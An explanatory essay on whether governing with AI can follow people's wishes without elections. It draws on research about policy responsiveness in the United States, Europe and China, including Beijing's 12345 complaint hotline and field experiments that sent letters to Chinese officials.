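# Can AI governance be responsive to people without being democratic in form?

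## What is the difference between responsive and democratic government?

A government is responsive if its policy follows what people want. It is democratic in form if the governed choose the people who run it and can remove them. The two often go together, because elections are the best-known way of making rulers listen, but a government can be either without the other. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this distinction matter in practice, because AI systems can turn millions of complaints, survey answers or traces of behaviour into proposals. A government might therefore learn what people want, and act on it, without holding a vote. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans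 and 31 per cent of Britons.

Elected governments sometimes act against a majority. In 2011 Ohio's legislature passed a law limiting collective bargaining by public employees, and in 2015 South Dakota's legislature reduced the minimum wage for teenagers. Voters repealed both laws by referendum. *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka 2025) includes them in a list of 33 laws that state legislatures passed and opponents then forced to a popular vote. Voters repealed 15 of the 33. The list leans towards contested laws, because opponents have to gather signatures to force a vote. Ohio and South Dakota are among the 23 American states that let citizens challenge a law in this way. In the other states, voters would have had to wait for a legislature willing to repeal the law.

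Beijing's residents, by contrast, cannot vote out the Communist Party leadership that runs the city, but they can call a hotline, 12345, about uncollected rubbish or a broken lift. The hotline took 25.8 million requests in 2025, and the city puts its resolution and satisfaction rates above 97 per cent, according to the newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News) in *7年多 北京12345受理约2亿件诉求* (2026). Residents can also complain to an AI agent in a city app. It asks where the rubbish is, how long it has been there and whether they have contacted the building's managers, then files the case. Officials have reason to act on complaints because the city rates their performance on response, resolution and satisfaction, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2026). Staff also search the calls for recurring problems, and 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) says in *一条热线“跑”出城市治理新速度* (2026)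 that this work has led to more than 500 policies.

All these figures come from the city or its newspapers, and an official whose rating depends on closing cases has a motive to record them as closed. Even if the figures are accurate, they show only that the government responds to requests, which is less than being accountable to the people who make them. Residents cannot use the hotline to change their leaders, although an Argentine scholar who toured the call centre told the state-run *Global Times* that it was "like a real democracy", as Shen (2026) reports in *Beijing’s 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance*.

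### Responsiveness, congruence and accountability

Much of the modern discussion starts from *Polyarchy*, where the political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) described a key characteristic of democracy as "the continuing responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens", whom it must consider political equals. He meant this as an ideal, like a perfect vacuum in physics, and called the real countries that come nearest to it "polyarchies". For responsiveness to last, he argued, citizens need to be able to form their preferences, express them, and have them weighed equally. He thought this required at least eight institutional guarantees in a large country, including free expression, alternative sources of information, the right to vote, and free and fair elections.

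Dahl called the connection between the guarantees and the opportunities evident enough to need no elaboration, so he assumed, rather than argued, that lasting responsiveness requires elections. He was also clear that holding a vote is not enough. The Soviet Union, for example, had universal suffrage but almost no room for opposition. Democracy in form therefore has to mean that voters can replace their rulers in practice.

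Hanna Pitkin argues in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that to represent people is to act in their interest and in a manner responsive to them. Her account draws on both of the rival views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, which treat representatives either as delegates who follow their constituents' preferences or as trustees who follow their own judgment. For Pitkin, representatives may act without instructions, and may even go against people's wishes if there is good reason to do so in terms of those people's interests. But they must always be ready to respond when people do express a wish, and institutions must secure that readiness. A government could therefore meet her standard for years on matters nobody had an opinion about, then fail it by not responding when somebody objected.

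*Responsiveness* means that policy changes because people's wishes change, and in the same direction. *Congruence* means that policy matches what a majority wants, whatever the reason. *Electoral accountability* means that rulers answer for their conduct because voters can remove them in regular elections.

More responsiveness does not always bring more congruence, as an example from Matsusaka shows. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 an hour and citizens want it to be $10, but then change their minds and want $11. Raising the wage by a dollar, to $12, would respond fully to the change but move policy away from what people want. They would get exactly what they want if the government ignored the change and left the wage at $11.

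The standard measures differ in the same way. For congruence, a researcher can score each legislator's vote 1 if it matches the majority view in the district and 0 if it does not, and take the average. For responsiveness, the researcher fits a line,

Y = α + βY\* + e,

where Y is what the legislator or government does, Y\* is what constituents prefer, and e stands for everything else that affects the decision. The slope β gives the change in policy that goes with a one-unit change in preferences. If β is 0, policy bears no relation to opinion. If β is 1 but α is large, policy moves in step with opinion while staying a fixed distance from it, always too high or always too low.

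The gap turns up in real data. Across the 4,192 votes that legislators cast on his 33 laws, Matsusaka found congruence of 66 per cent, where random voting would give 50. When he compared the two measures law by law and chamber by chamber, the slope did not reliably predict congruence. Using opinion surveys instead of referendums, Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, examined 39 policies across the American states and found policy highly responsive to opinion but congruent with the majority only half the time. (A slope across districts or states at one moment is a correlation. To show that policy changed *because* wishes did, a researcher has to follow both over time.)

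Accountability, by contrast, concerns what happens to rulers after they act. In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Manin, Przeworski and Stokes call a government responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens have signalled they prefer, and accountable if citizens can tell good governments from bad ones and keep or dismiss them accordingly. A government that defied the polls, got results that voters came to like, and won re-election would be accountable without having been responsive. The signals they list include opinion polls, demonstrations and letter campaigns as well as votes, so their definition of responsiveness doesn't rule out a government that learns what citizens want by means other than elections.

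### How much of democracy is responsiveness?

Scholars disagree about how much a responsive government without elections would achieve. In *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, Andrew Sabl (2015) finds that empirical political scientists, especially those who study the United States, often treat responsiveness as the main indicator of how good a democracy is, and cite "democratic theory" in support. Yet democratic theorists almost universally reject that standard. Sabl thinks they have sound reasons, and that pure responsiveness is not a neutral or very persuasive criterion. But he also wants theorists to show more respect for the opinions people hold, and to worry more about evidence that the median voter's opinion has little independent effect on policy.

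Scudder and Grillos give some of those reasons in a *forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* introduced by Ryan (2026). People in a large society disagree, so a policy that responds to some of them will disappoint others, but each can fairly claim a chance to influence the result. A government that stripped a minority of its political rights because a large majority wanted it to would be responsive but undemocratic. People's wishes also change as they argue with one another, so it is odd to treat their initial wishes as a fixed target. Scudder and Grillos propose looking at "uptake", meaning whether those in power gave a view fair consideration. They cite experimental evidence that Americans value being heard by elected officials about as much as getting the policy they asked for.

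If the theorists are right, an unelected government that closely followed public opinion would have one democratic good but might still lack the others. Responsiveness still matters, and Scudder and Grillos themselves call a system democratically deficient if its policy does not respond to people's preferences at all.

### Influence, coincidence and goodwill

Policy can match public opinion for different reasons. Imagine three cities where most residents want low bus fares and have them. In the first, an elected council keeps fares low because its members expect to lose their seats otherwise. In the second, a factory owner runs the city and keeps fares low so that his workers arrive on time. In the third, an unelected governor keeps fares low because opinion surveys show that residents want this and the governor likes to please them. A researcher who compared fares with opinion in a single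 year would find that policy matched majority opinion in all three cities.

Then the residents change their minds and ask for more expensive but more frequent buses. The council has a reason to change its policy. The factory owner does nothing unless the new timetable happens to suit his shifts, because his policy never depended on what residents wanted. The governor makes the change as long as she stays in office, keeps her good intentions, and accepts any disadvantage to herself. Her policy is responsive because it changes in response to what residents want, but they have no way to ensure that it stays responsive.

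Manin and colleagues point out that nothing prevents a dictator from knowing what people want and doing it. They set this possibility aside because it depends on the luck of "who the dictator happens to be", whereas democratic theory claims that elections systematically produce representative government. That claim can be tested, and their own volume contains both positive and deeply sceptical answers. Elected governments also often do what people want by coincidence. Scudder and Grillos note that some congruence is to be expected simply because citizens and their representatives already agree.

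People can have influence without elections, because a ruler who fears strikes or needs them to pay taxes has a reason to follow their wishes. Beijing's hotline seems to combine influence with something closer to goodwill. Residents have influence over district officials, who respond because their superiors count the complaints, but the superiors can choose to stop counting. The most informative cases are therefore those in which people come to want something the ruler does not, and a high rate of resolved complaints about rubbish provides little evidence about such cases.

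### Four ways of governing with AI

"AI governance" can refer to governing *with* AI or to governing AI itself. An authority governs with AI when it uses AI to gather people's wishes, combine them, or propose or make decisions. Governing AI means making rules about what AI systems may do, whose instructions they follow, and who checks them. Legislatures and regulators make some of these rules. The companies that build the systems make many others, and the public cannot vote out those companies' directors. The two activities overlap because somebody has to translate contested ideas such as fairness into measures that software can apply. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a review of research on AI and representation, treats control over that translation as a form of political power.

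Arrangements for governing with AI differ in who sets the goals, who decides, and whether voters can remove anyone.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who decides | Whom voters can remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advising elected leaders | The leaders | The leaders, or software within limits they set | The leaders |
| AI serving an unelected authority | The authority | The authority and its officials | Nobody |
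| Data democracy | The population, through data about it | Politicians who read the data or, in the full version, an AI system | The politicians, if any remain |
| Algocracy | An AI system | The AI system | Nobody |

Under elected leaders, Rymon expects representatives to design how automated decisions are made. They would set the software's aims and limits, and would explain and answer for what it did. The method suits routine administration, where the goal is clear and stable and similar cases recur. It suits abortion or same-sex marriage badly, because disagreements about those are not about how best to reach a shared goal. Voters could still remove their leaders, though that power may weaken in practice. People who supervise a machine that usually outperforms them tend to approve whatever it proposes, and a minister who does that will have trouble justifying the decision afterwards.

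An unelected government can use the same tools. In Beijing, AI records complaints, sends them to the right department and forecasts call volume, while the Party leadership decides what the system is for. The software may well make such a government better informed, and so more responsive where it already wants to respond, but it gives residents no new power over the leadership.

Data democracy is the writer Jamie Susskind's term, from *Future Politics* (2018), for a central system that would gather people's data into a detailed profile of public opinion, to supplement voting or replace it. The argument is that people's journeys, purchases, searches, social media activity and even metabolic rates give a fuller and more current picture of what they want than an occasional vote. In Susskind's version, politicians use the profile when they legislate. Lechterman adds that if politicians are there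 only to process preferences, an AI system might do it more reliably, and could propose or carry out the policies itself.

He first objects that hours of late-night scrolling or impulse buying may reflect people's weaknesses more than their values. Some wishes are hateful or confused even when the data record them correctly, and it is unclear whether they should count equally. He considers the loss of public debate a more fundamental problem, since many theorists hold that people find out what they want partly by giving reasons to one another. Control is also a problem, because whoever runs the system chooses which data count and how much, and a population with no vote could not dismiss that person.

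The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed a seemingly similar system that gives citizens a more active part. In a 2018 talk, he suggested that each citizen train a personal bot, which would negotiate with other citizens' bots to write and approve laws, reducing or eliminating the role of human politicians. Researchers have since begun to experiment with AI that votes on people's behalf. Lechterman reads Hidalgo's proposal as direct democracy made practical at scale. He grants that it might make policy more responsive, but doubts that politicians only process preferences, since they also bargain, draw on expertise and exercise judgment. He also worries that people with more education and leisure would train better bots, while elected representatives at least have to compete for everyone's approval.

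Under algocracy, policy need not follow people's wishes. As Lechterman imagines it, an AI system would study everything that humanity has digitised and then govern by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It would have data about what citizens want, but would itself decide when those wishes were relevant and which of them deserved weight. Its policies might match majority opinion for long periods, but on any matter where it judged people's wishes irrelevant, the match would be a coincidence, and the policy would not change if those wishes did. Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should ever hand decisions over to AI on such terms.

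## How closely does policy follow opinion where leaders are elected?

Elected governments are the natural comparison for a government without elections. They follow opinion less closely than many people suppose, though political scientists disagree about how much less. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters have for decades asked people about particular proposals before politicians decided on them.

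Researchers take questions from those polls that ask whether people favour or oppose a specific change, such as a cut in a particular tax, and check whether the change happened in the next few years. If proposals with 70 per cent support are adopted more often than proposals with 30 per cent, policy and opinion are related. To find out whose opinion counts, researchers split the answers by income and check whether adoption becomes more likely as one group's support rises while the other's stays the same.

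### The finding of no influence

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) applied this method to 1,779 survey questions about federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. Gilens and his assistants had searched news reports, government data and congressional publications to establish whether each proposed change took place within four years. Because surveys report income in different brackets, Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to each question to estimate support at fixed points in the income distribution. The study used people at the midpoint to represent average citizens and people at the 90th percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, to represent the economic elite. It also counted the powerful interest groups for and against each change.

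In simplified form, their model is

A = a + b₁M + b₂R + b₃G + e,

where A is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it did not, M and R are support among middle-income and affluent people, G is the balance of interest groups, and e is everything else. Each b shows how adoption varies with one group's position while the other two stay fixed. When Gilens and Page entered the groups one at a time, all three seemed to matter, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they entered all three together, the affluent kept 0.76 and interest groups 0.56, but average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

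A proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it, if the other groups were neutral. But the chance was 18 per cent when one in five affluent citizens were in favour and 45 per cent when four in five were.

Average citizens often want what the affluent want, and then they get it. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence", and they did not conclude that average citizens usually lose. Suppose a government always does what the rich want, and the rich and ordinary people agree on 90 of 100 proposals. Ordinary people get their way 90 times but have no influence. They lose all ten disagreements, and if they changed their minds about any of the other 90, policy would stay the same. If the rich changed their minds about 30 of the 90, ordinary people would get their way only 60 times, even though their own views and the way the government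 makes decisions had stayed the same.

The study also found that large majorities often fail to get change. When at least 80 per cent of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time. Even strong support from both the affluent and interest groups raised the rate only to 56 per cent. Gilens and Page attribute this to features of the American system that make any change difficult, such as its two legislative chambers, separation of powers and congressional rules.

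### What critics found in the same data

The figure of 90 in the example is close to the real one. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), examined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594, or 89.6 per cent. Of the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted on 98 and middle-income people on 87.

| Who wanted the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
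| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The middle, against the affluent | 78 | 20 | 58 |
| The affluent, against the middle | 107 | 40 | 67 |

*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) had counted the same 185 disagreements and concluded that they contradict the claim that average citizens generally lose when they disagree with elites. That is right about who got what, but the near-even score is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because middle-income people more often favored the status quo and most proposals fail. A government that ignored both groups and adopted 60 of the 185 proposals by lottery would, on average, have given middle-income people about 98 wins and the affluent about 87, the reverse of the actual score.

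The adoption rates are more informative. Proposals passed 37 per cent of the time when only the affluent wanted them and 26 per cent of the time when only the middle did. Branham and colleagues take this as a real but modest advantage. The affluent sometimes used it to move policy to the left. A majority of them supported access to the abortion pill RU-486 when most middle-income people opposed it, and the policy changed. Still, over 22 years the affluent got 15 conservative policies passed against the wishes of the middle, while the middle got none passed against the wishes of the affluent.

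Bashir also challenged the regression. When two groups' support rises and falls together, a regression can't easily separate their influence. The correlation between middle and affluent support was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data in which the middle had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and in over 20 per cent of trials the regression estimated the middle's influence at essentially zero. But the way he built and selected the data had already shrunk the middle's influence before he ran the regression, which makes the result less damaging.

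His simpler observations are more convincing. The model accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Changes that neither the middle nor the affluent wanted happened 23 per cent of the time. Even when at least 80 per cent of the affluent wanted a change, they got it only 52 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the middle.

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that coincidence extends further than Gilens and Page supposed. For example, 72 per cent of middle-income people might favour more school funding and 52 per cent a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of the affluent. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but both prefer school funding to the wage increase. A politician with time for only one bill would choose school funding whichever group she listened to. Across the real questions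 on which the two groups differed by more than ten points, their levels of support still had a correlation of 0.68.

### Why the data cannot settle whose wishes count

Eleven years later, Enns (2026) went further in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. He examined a method that Gilens had used in earlier work and many others had copied, which keeps only the questions on which two income groups differ by more than ten points. Four invented kinds of proposal show the problem with this seemingly obvious way to tell the groups apart.

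| Kind of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The affluent like A and B more, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, adoption rises by ten points when support among the poor rises by twenty. Across all four, adoption rises steadily with support among the affluent, but it averages 40 per cent whether support among the poor is 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Only the affluent seem to count because combining the pairs hides the relationship with support among the poor, an effect that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

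Two different governments could have produced these numbers, and the table can't show which one did. One follows the affluent and ignores the poor. The other gives both groups equal weight, but something else, such as lobbying by large companies, adds ten points to the chances of A and B.

Enns found the same ambiguity in the real data. On the 723 questions where the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten points, Gilens's method gave coefficients of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. These became 0.33 and 0.31 after Enns allowed for the higher average adoption rate of proposals that the affluent liked more. He then simulated a government that gave the two groups equal weight, and Gilens's method still showed almost no influence for the poor. When he simulated a government that listened only to the affluent and applied a correction for the paradox, the result was about 0.3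 for both groups, even though the poor had no influence.

Enns concludes that these data only allow researchers to treat the public as a single body. When the public is treated this way, policy follows its opinion about as strongly as it follows interest groups. This is better news for democracy than the original finding, but it doesn't rule out coincidence. Overall public opinion correlates at 0.95 with opinion among the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would also seem to follow the public.

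This evidence leaves out the very rich. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile. Gilens and Page had defended their measure with a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2 per cent of earners were much closer to those of the top 10 per cent than to those of the average respondent. Enns does not accept that people at the 90th percentile can stand in for billionaires. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to him that political influence must rise steeply towards the top of the income scale. Enns agreed, but said that a study of the 90th percentile could not show it.

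Good evidence supports neither the claim that average Americans have no influence on policy nor the claim that they have as much as the affluent.

### Majorities in the American states

Research on the states avoids some of these difficulties by comparing places where public opinion differs. Lax and Phillips find that state policy is highly responsive to opinion, yet matches the majority only half the time. These findings can both be true if states need more than a bare majority before they act. If every state adopted a certain law once 65 per cent of its residents supported it, states with more support would be more likely to have the law, which a researcher would record as strong responsiveness. But states where support was between 50 and 65 per cent would not have the law, even though most of their residents wanted it.

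Other estimates of how often policy matches majority opinion are similarly low. Matsusaka (2010) looked at ten prominent issues in all 50 states and found a match 59 per cent of the time, nine points better than chance. His later figure of 66 per cent was for legislators' votes, and he notes that studies of specific policies generally find a match only about half the time. With newer data, *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* confirms the shortfall and finds some improvement on seven prominent health care and immigration questions. States were more likely to bring their policy into line with majority opinion when the majority was large.

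All these figures are snapshots. To see whether policy changes because opinion does, Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, followed the states from 1936 to 2014. They found that the liberalism of a state's public predicts later changes in its policies, on economic questions and even more on social ones. Policy responds slowly, through small adjustments that add up to large shifts over many years. The response has grown stronger over time and is stronger outside the South, as MIT News reported.

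Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in party control explain only a fraction of policy's response to public opinion, and that much of the response seems to come from officials who adapt while in office. Caughey and Warshaw also found no sign that states with referendums and citizen initiatives respond more than others. Officials may adapt because they fear losing the next election or for some other reason, and comparing elected with appointed officials is a better way to find out which.

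### The thermostat

Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), give an account of how policy and opinion adjust to each other. They compare the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. On spending, for example, the public's demand for more is the gap between what it wants and what it has:

Rₜ = P\*ₜ − Pₜ,

where P\* is the level of spending the public prefers, P is the actual level, and t is the year. The government then responds to the gap:

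ΔPₜ = c + γRₜ₋₁ + δGₜ₋₁ + e.

Here ΔP is the change in spending, c is a constant, G is the party in power, and e stands for other influences. If γ is positive, the government raises spending when people want more and cuts it when they want less.

Suppose people want the government to spend $120 billion on health and it spends $100 billion. If the government closes half the remaining gap each year, spending rises to $110 billion and then $115 billion, and the gap shrinks from $20 billion to $10 billion and then $5 billion. A pollster who asks whether the government should spend more, less or the same will find that demand for more is falling, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. This requires people to notice that spending has gone up. If they didn't, they would keep asking for more, and the government would have no useful signal to follow.

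A government that works this way avoids the mistake in Matsusaka's minimum-wage example. Once people came to accept the existing wage, the gap would close and the government would leave the wage alone. Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found adjustment in both directions, mainly in areas people care about.

The party in power is the equation's only term related to elections. The response γ could be positive because leaders fear losing office or because they have another reason to keep people content. In principle, an unelected government with good surveys could also behave like a thermostat, provided that people were free to say when a policy had gone far enough.

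### Unequal responsiveness in Europe

A systematic review, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, finds that differences in responsiveness between income groups are weaker in the United States than in other developed democracies. Among the studies that followed Gilens's approach, Schakel (2021) on the Netherlands and Mathisen (2022) on Norway both found that policy was much more responsive to the affluent than to the poor. These findings suggest that campaign money is not the main reason American governments favour the affluent, because if it were, we would expect less bias in countries where private donations matter less.

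Enns's 2026 article casts doubt on this research as well, since many of the European studies share the methods he criticises. Some keep only the questions on which income groups differ. Others, including several that compare countries, put the difference between the groups into the regression as a variable of its own. With M for support in the middle and R for support among the affluent, such a model is

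A = a + b(R − M), which is the same as A = a + bR − bM.

The equation forces the estimated influence of the middle to be equal in size to that of the affluent and opposite in sign. If b is positive, the middle will therefore seem to have *negative* influence. Adding M as a separate variable removes that restriction, but the result is the ordinary model with R and M, in which it is again hard to tell their effects apart.

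Enns reanalysed American data, so he has shown only that the European findings could be products of the method. He also cites studies that find policy closer to the wishes of middle-income people, or even the poor, depending on the issue and the party in power. For now the evidence doesn't support a ranking of countries, but it gives some reason to doubt that elections make governments respond equally to rich and poor anywhere, even where campaigns are cheap.

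### Do voters punish rulers for the right things?

The research discussed so far is about whether policy matches people's wishes. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels question whether elections work in the way that is supposed to produce that match. In their view, most people vote from social identity and party loyalty rather than for a party's policies, and often take their opinions on policy from the party they already support. They also argue that voters fail at a simpler kind of control, keeping governments that perform well and dismissing those that perform badly, because voters punish rulers for events that no ruler could have prevented.

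Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish leaders for events outside their control. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. On the economy, which governments do affect, they found that voters gave far more weight to the months just before an election than to the rest of the term. Leaders who face such voters have less reason to govern well, because a drought or a well-timed boom may decide whether they stay in office, however well they have governed.

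Fowler and Hall (2018) checked the shark result against every fatal attack in American history, using county returns for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party, and the New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they changed the details of the analysis. The evidence on weather has held up better, but it may also reflect less badly on voters. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters do punish presidents and governors for storm damage, but react much more strongly to how those leaders respond, such as whether the governor asks for federal aid and whether the president grants it. Voters can also learn from a flood whether anyone had maintained the flood defences, which they could not easily have found out otherwise.

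Voters who pay attention to what leaders do can still give them bad incentives. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that voters reward leaders for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although preparation saves far more money in the long run. Some philosophers cite findings like these to argue that better-informed people should have more power.

Even if voters often dismiss leaders for poor reasons, policy can still follow opinion, because politicians who cannot predict which grievance will lose them the next election have reason to avoid causing any. Caughey and Warshaw's evidence that officials adapt in office is consistent with this. But if this explanation is right, elections work more through politicians' caution than through voters' judgment, and cautious politicians will mostly avoid offending voters on matters that voters are likely to notice.

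### The standard an alternative would have to beat

An unelected government that commissioned honest surveys and did what the majority wanted on two-thirds of questions would equal or beat most of the American estimates of congruence. It would not need to survey everyone, because a government that always followed the majority of the affluent on Gilens's 1,779 questions would have matched the majority of middle-income people on 89.6 per cent of them. A high rate of agreement between policy and opinion is therefore poor evidence that people have any influence, whether or not the government is elected.

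Elected governments in the American states have moved their policies towards public opinion for eight decades, through many changes of leadership. An unelected government would find that record hard to match. It might move faster, since it need not get its decisions through two legislative chambers and a court. But those obstacles also protect people who like things as they are, and without them a ruler can also act quickly against what people want.

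A fair test would also have to use the same kinds of question. Complaints to a city hotline are no substitute for the US survey questions on taxes, abortion, trade and defence, on which the public and its leaders sometimes wanted different things.

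## How responsive are governments that cannot be voted out?

Much of the evidence on unelected governments comes from China. The Communist Party decides who runs the country's cities and counties. Apart from village elections, citizens vote directly only for delegates to the two lowest levels of people's congress, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses* (2025). Political scientists have tested how Chinese officials treat the public by writing to them as ordinary citizens and counting the replies. Answering a letter is a much smaller step than changing a policy, so these experiments measure responsiveness only in a weak sense. But unlike the American research on polls and policy, they can show what makes an official respond, because the researchers assign the wording of each letter at random.

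### Letters to 2,103 counties

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese county governments, always under the same common male name. The man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, could not find work, and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. He had applied for Dibao, a cash benefit for households below a local income limit, through his residential committee, which told him he was not eligible. He asked whether the county could help.

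About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. In the rest, the writer added a threat or a claim of loyalty.

| What the writer added | Counties | Replied | Difference from plain request | Replied in public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | – | 21% |
| People around him had the same problem, and they would work out what to do together | 525 | 42% | +10 points | 32% |
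| He would have to report the matter to higher officials | 531 | 40% | +8 points | 26% |
| He was a long-standing and loyal Party member | 528 | 36% | +4 points | 25% |

The four-point rise for Party members and the gap between the two threats could each easily be due to chance, though Party membership did help in counties with active forums. The effect of the first threat is surprising because its wording was so mild. Most people who commented on the design beforehand thought it too weak to make any difference.

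Officials' replies were also more often public when the writer hinted at joint action. Any visitor to the forum could see 76 per cent of those replies, compared with 64 per cent when he threatened to go to higher officials. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public answer is an easy way to reach several people who share a grievance, whereas an official worried about his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly. The hint of joint action may also have worked partly through superiors. A county official might fear that a protest would damage his chances of promotion, or might just find protests disruptive, and the experiment can't separate these motives.

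Because the family was invented, the researchers could not find out whether a reply would have led to a payment. The baseline of 32 per cent also leaves out counties where they found no forum or could not post on it. If those counties are counted as not replying, the figure falls to 23 per cent.

### Are these reply rates high or low?

For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou (2017) sent 1,225 letters to prefectural governments in China in 2012 and 2013 through the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online channel for questions and complaints that almost every prefecture now has. They wrote as unemployed people, migrant workers, recent graduates and entrepreneurs, asking about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes or how to start a company. Officials gave useful answers to 43 per cent of the letters. They helped migrant workers and graduates about equally often,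 which counts against the idea that officials answer mainly to win over the elite.

Distelhorst and Hou set their result beside those of similar experiments in democracies, some of which are in this table.

| Who received the request | Subject | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US local election officials | Voter identification | 78% |
| US state legislators | Registering to vote | 57% |
| Chinese mayors' offices | Benefits and regulations | 43% |
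| US state legislators | Unemployment | 42% |
| Italian local officials | How policies work | 33% |
| South African local councillors | Infrastructure | 22% |
| US state legislators | Their position on immigration | 19% |

The experiments differ too much to rank countries by their results. Questions about a politician's opinions usually get fewer answers than requests for help, no matter who receives them. An American state legislator has a small staff, while a Chinese prefecture has a large bureaucracy serving nearly four million residents on average.

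For *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023) removed some of these differences by sending the same letter, in translation, to mayors' offices in more than 6,000 cities. The writer wanted to open a factory and asked where to find the rules. Chinese cities answered 36 per cent of the time, German cities 37 per cent and American cities 23 per cent, even though American offices that had not replied within a week received the letter again. The Chinese cities were much larger, with 430,000 residents on average against about 60,000 in the other two countries. Size may explain part of China's lead over the United States, since larger and richer cities within China were more likely to answer, though Köhler and colleagues doubt that size matters much for such a simple request.

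An office clearly doesn't need elections to answer routine questions about as often as offices in democracies do. In Germany and the United States, offices in places with higher turnout were no more likely to answer, which suggests that voters have little influence on whether a clerk replies to an email. *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan* reports that elected local officials in Taiwan are less likely to respond than appointed ones, and write shorter and poorer replies when they do. Letters like these mainly test how well an office runs, and can't show whether a government would change a tax or a law because people wanted it to.

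### From a phone call to a ranking

Residents' complaints to Beijing's 12345 hotline directly affect officials' performance scores. Phone calls made up 87 per cent of requests in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. During a call, software searches official information, suggests answers to the operator and helps draft a work order, which the operator can edit. The hotline then sends the order to the local authority, city department or public service company responsible. Afterwards, the resident judges the result (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Pioneers Swift Response to Public Complaints*, 2024).

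The city uses those judgments to compare offices. In 2022 it evaluated all 343 of its streets and towns twelve times, according to China Daily's *Immediate response to complaints* (2023). Two streets in Beijing E-Town, a development zone, came first nine times. E-Town's average resolution rate had risen by ten percentage points in a year, to 96 per cent. The Beijing Municipal Government reported that the citywide rate rose from 53 per cent to 97 per cent in the six years after the scheme began in 2019.

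Part of that rise may be real, since officials who know the city is counting have a reason to mend the lift. But small differences in the score matter, which adds to the temptation to inflate it. For a street office with 1,000 complaints, the difference between resolving 96 and 97 per cent is ten complaints. If most offices score close to the average, ten residents' answers can move an office many places in the ranking, and persuading those residents to say they are satisfied may be easier than solving their problems.

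AI does mostly clerical work in this process. In 2024 the hotline centre began testing a robot that calls residents back to ask about the response, the outcome and their satisfaction, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024). This may be the most consequential tool, because it can reach more people than human callers can and would be harder for a street office to influence.

### Complaints as inspection

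A city's leaders can't inspect every lift, and the officials responsible for the broken ones have a reason to hide them. By inviting complaints and counting them, leaders can learn about the faults from residents, who have a reason to report them because they have to climb the stairs. This helps to explain why the threat to report a county to higher officials worked in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since citizens who had no power to punish the county could still inform somebody who did.

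Distelhorst and Hou explain that leaders might also want people to receive good answers because letters provide information that is hard to get in other ways. The press isn't free to report official failures, and people who fear punishment may keep their real opinions to themselves. Writing a letter takes time, so people will bother only if they need help and think they have a reasonable chance of getting it. If officials ignore the letters, people stop writing and the leadership loses that information. In their data, useful replies were more common in prefectures with more strikes and less farming. Local government revenue made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for those two factors. The pattern is only a correlation, but it is consistent with service improving where people demand more of it.

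On this account, an unelected government has a reason to respond that doesn't depend on kindness. AI could weaken that reason. A government that learned about broken lifts from sensors, or about discontent from private messages, would need fewer letters from citizens and would lose less by ignoring them.

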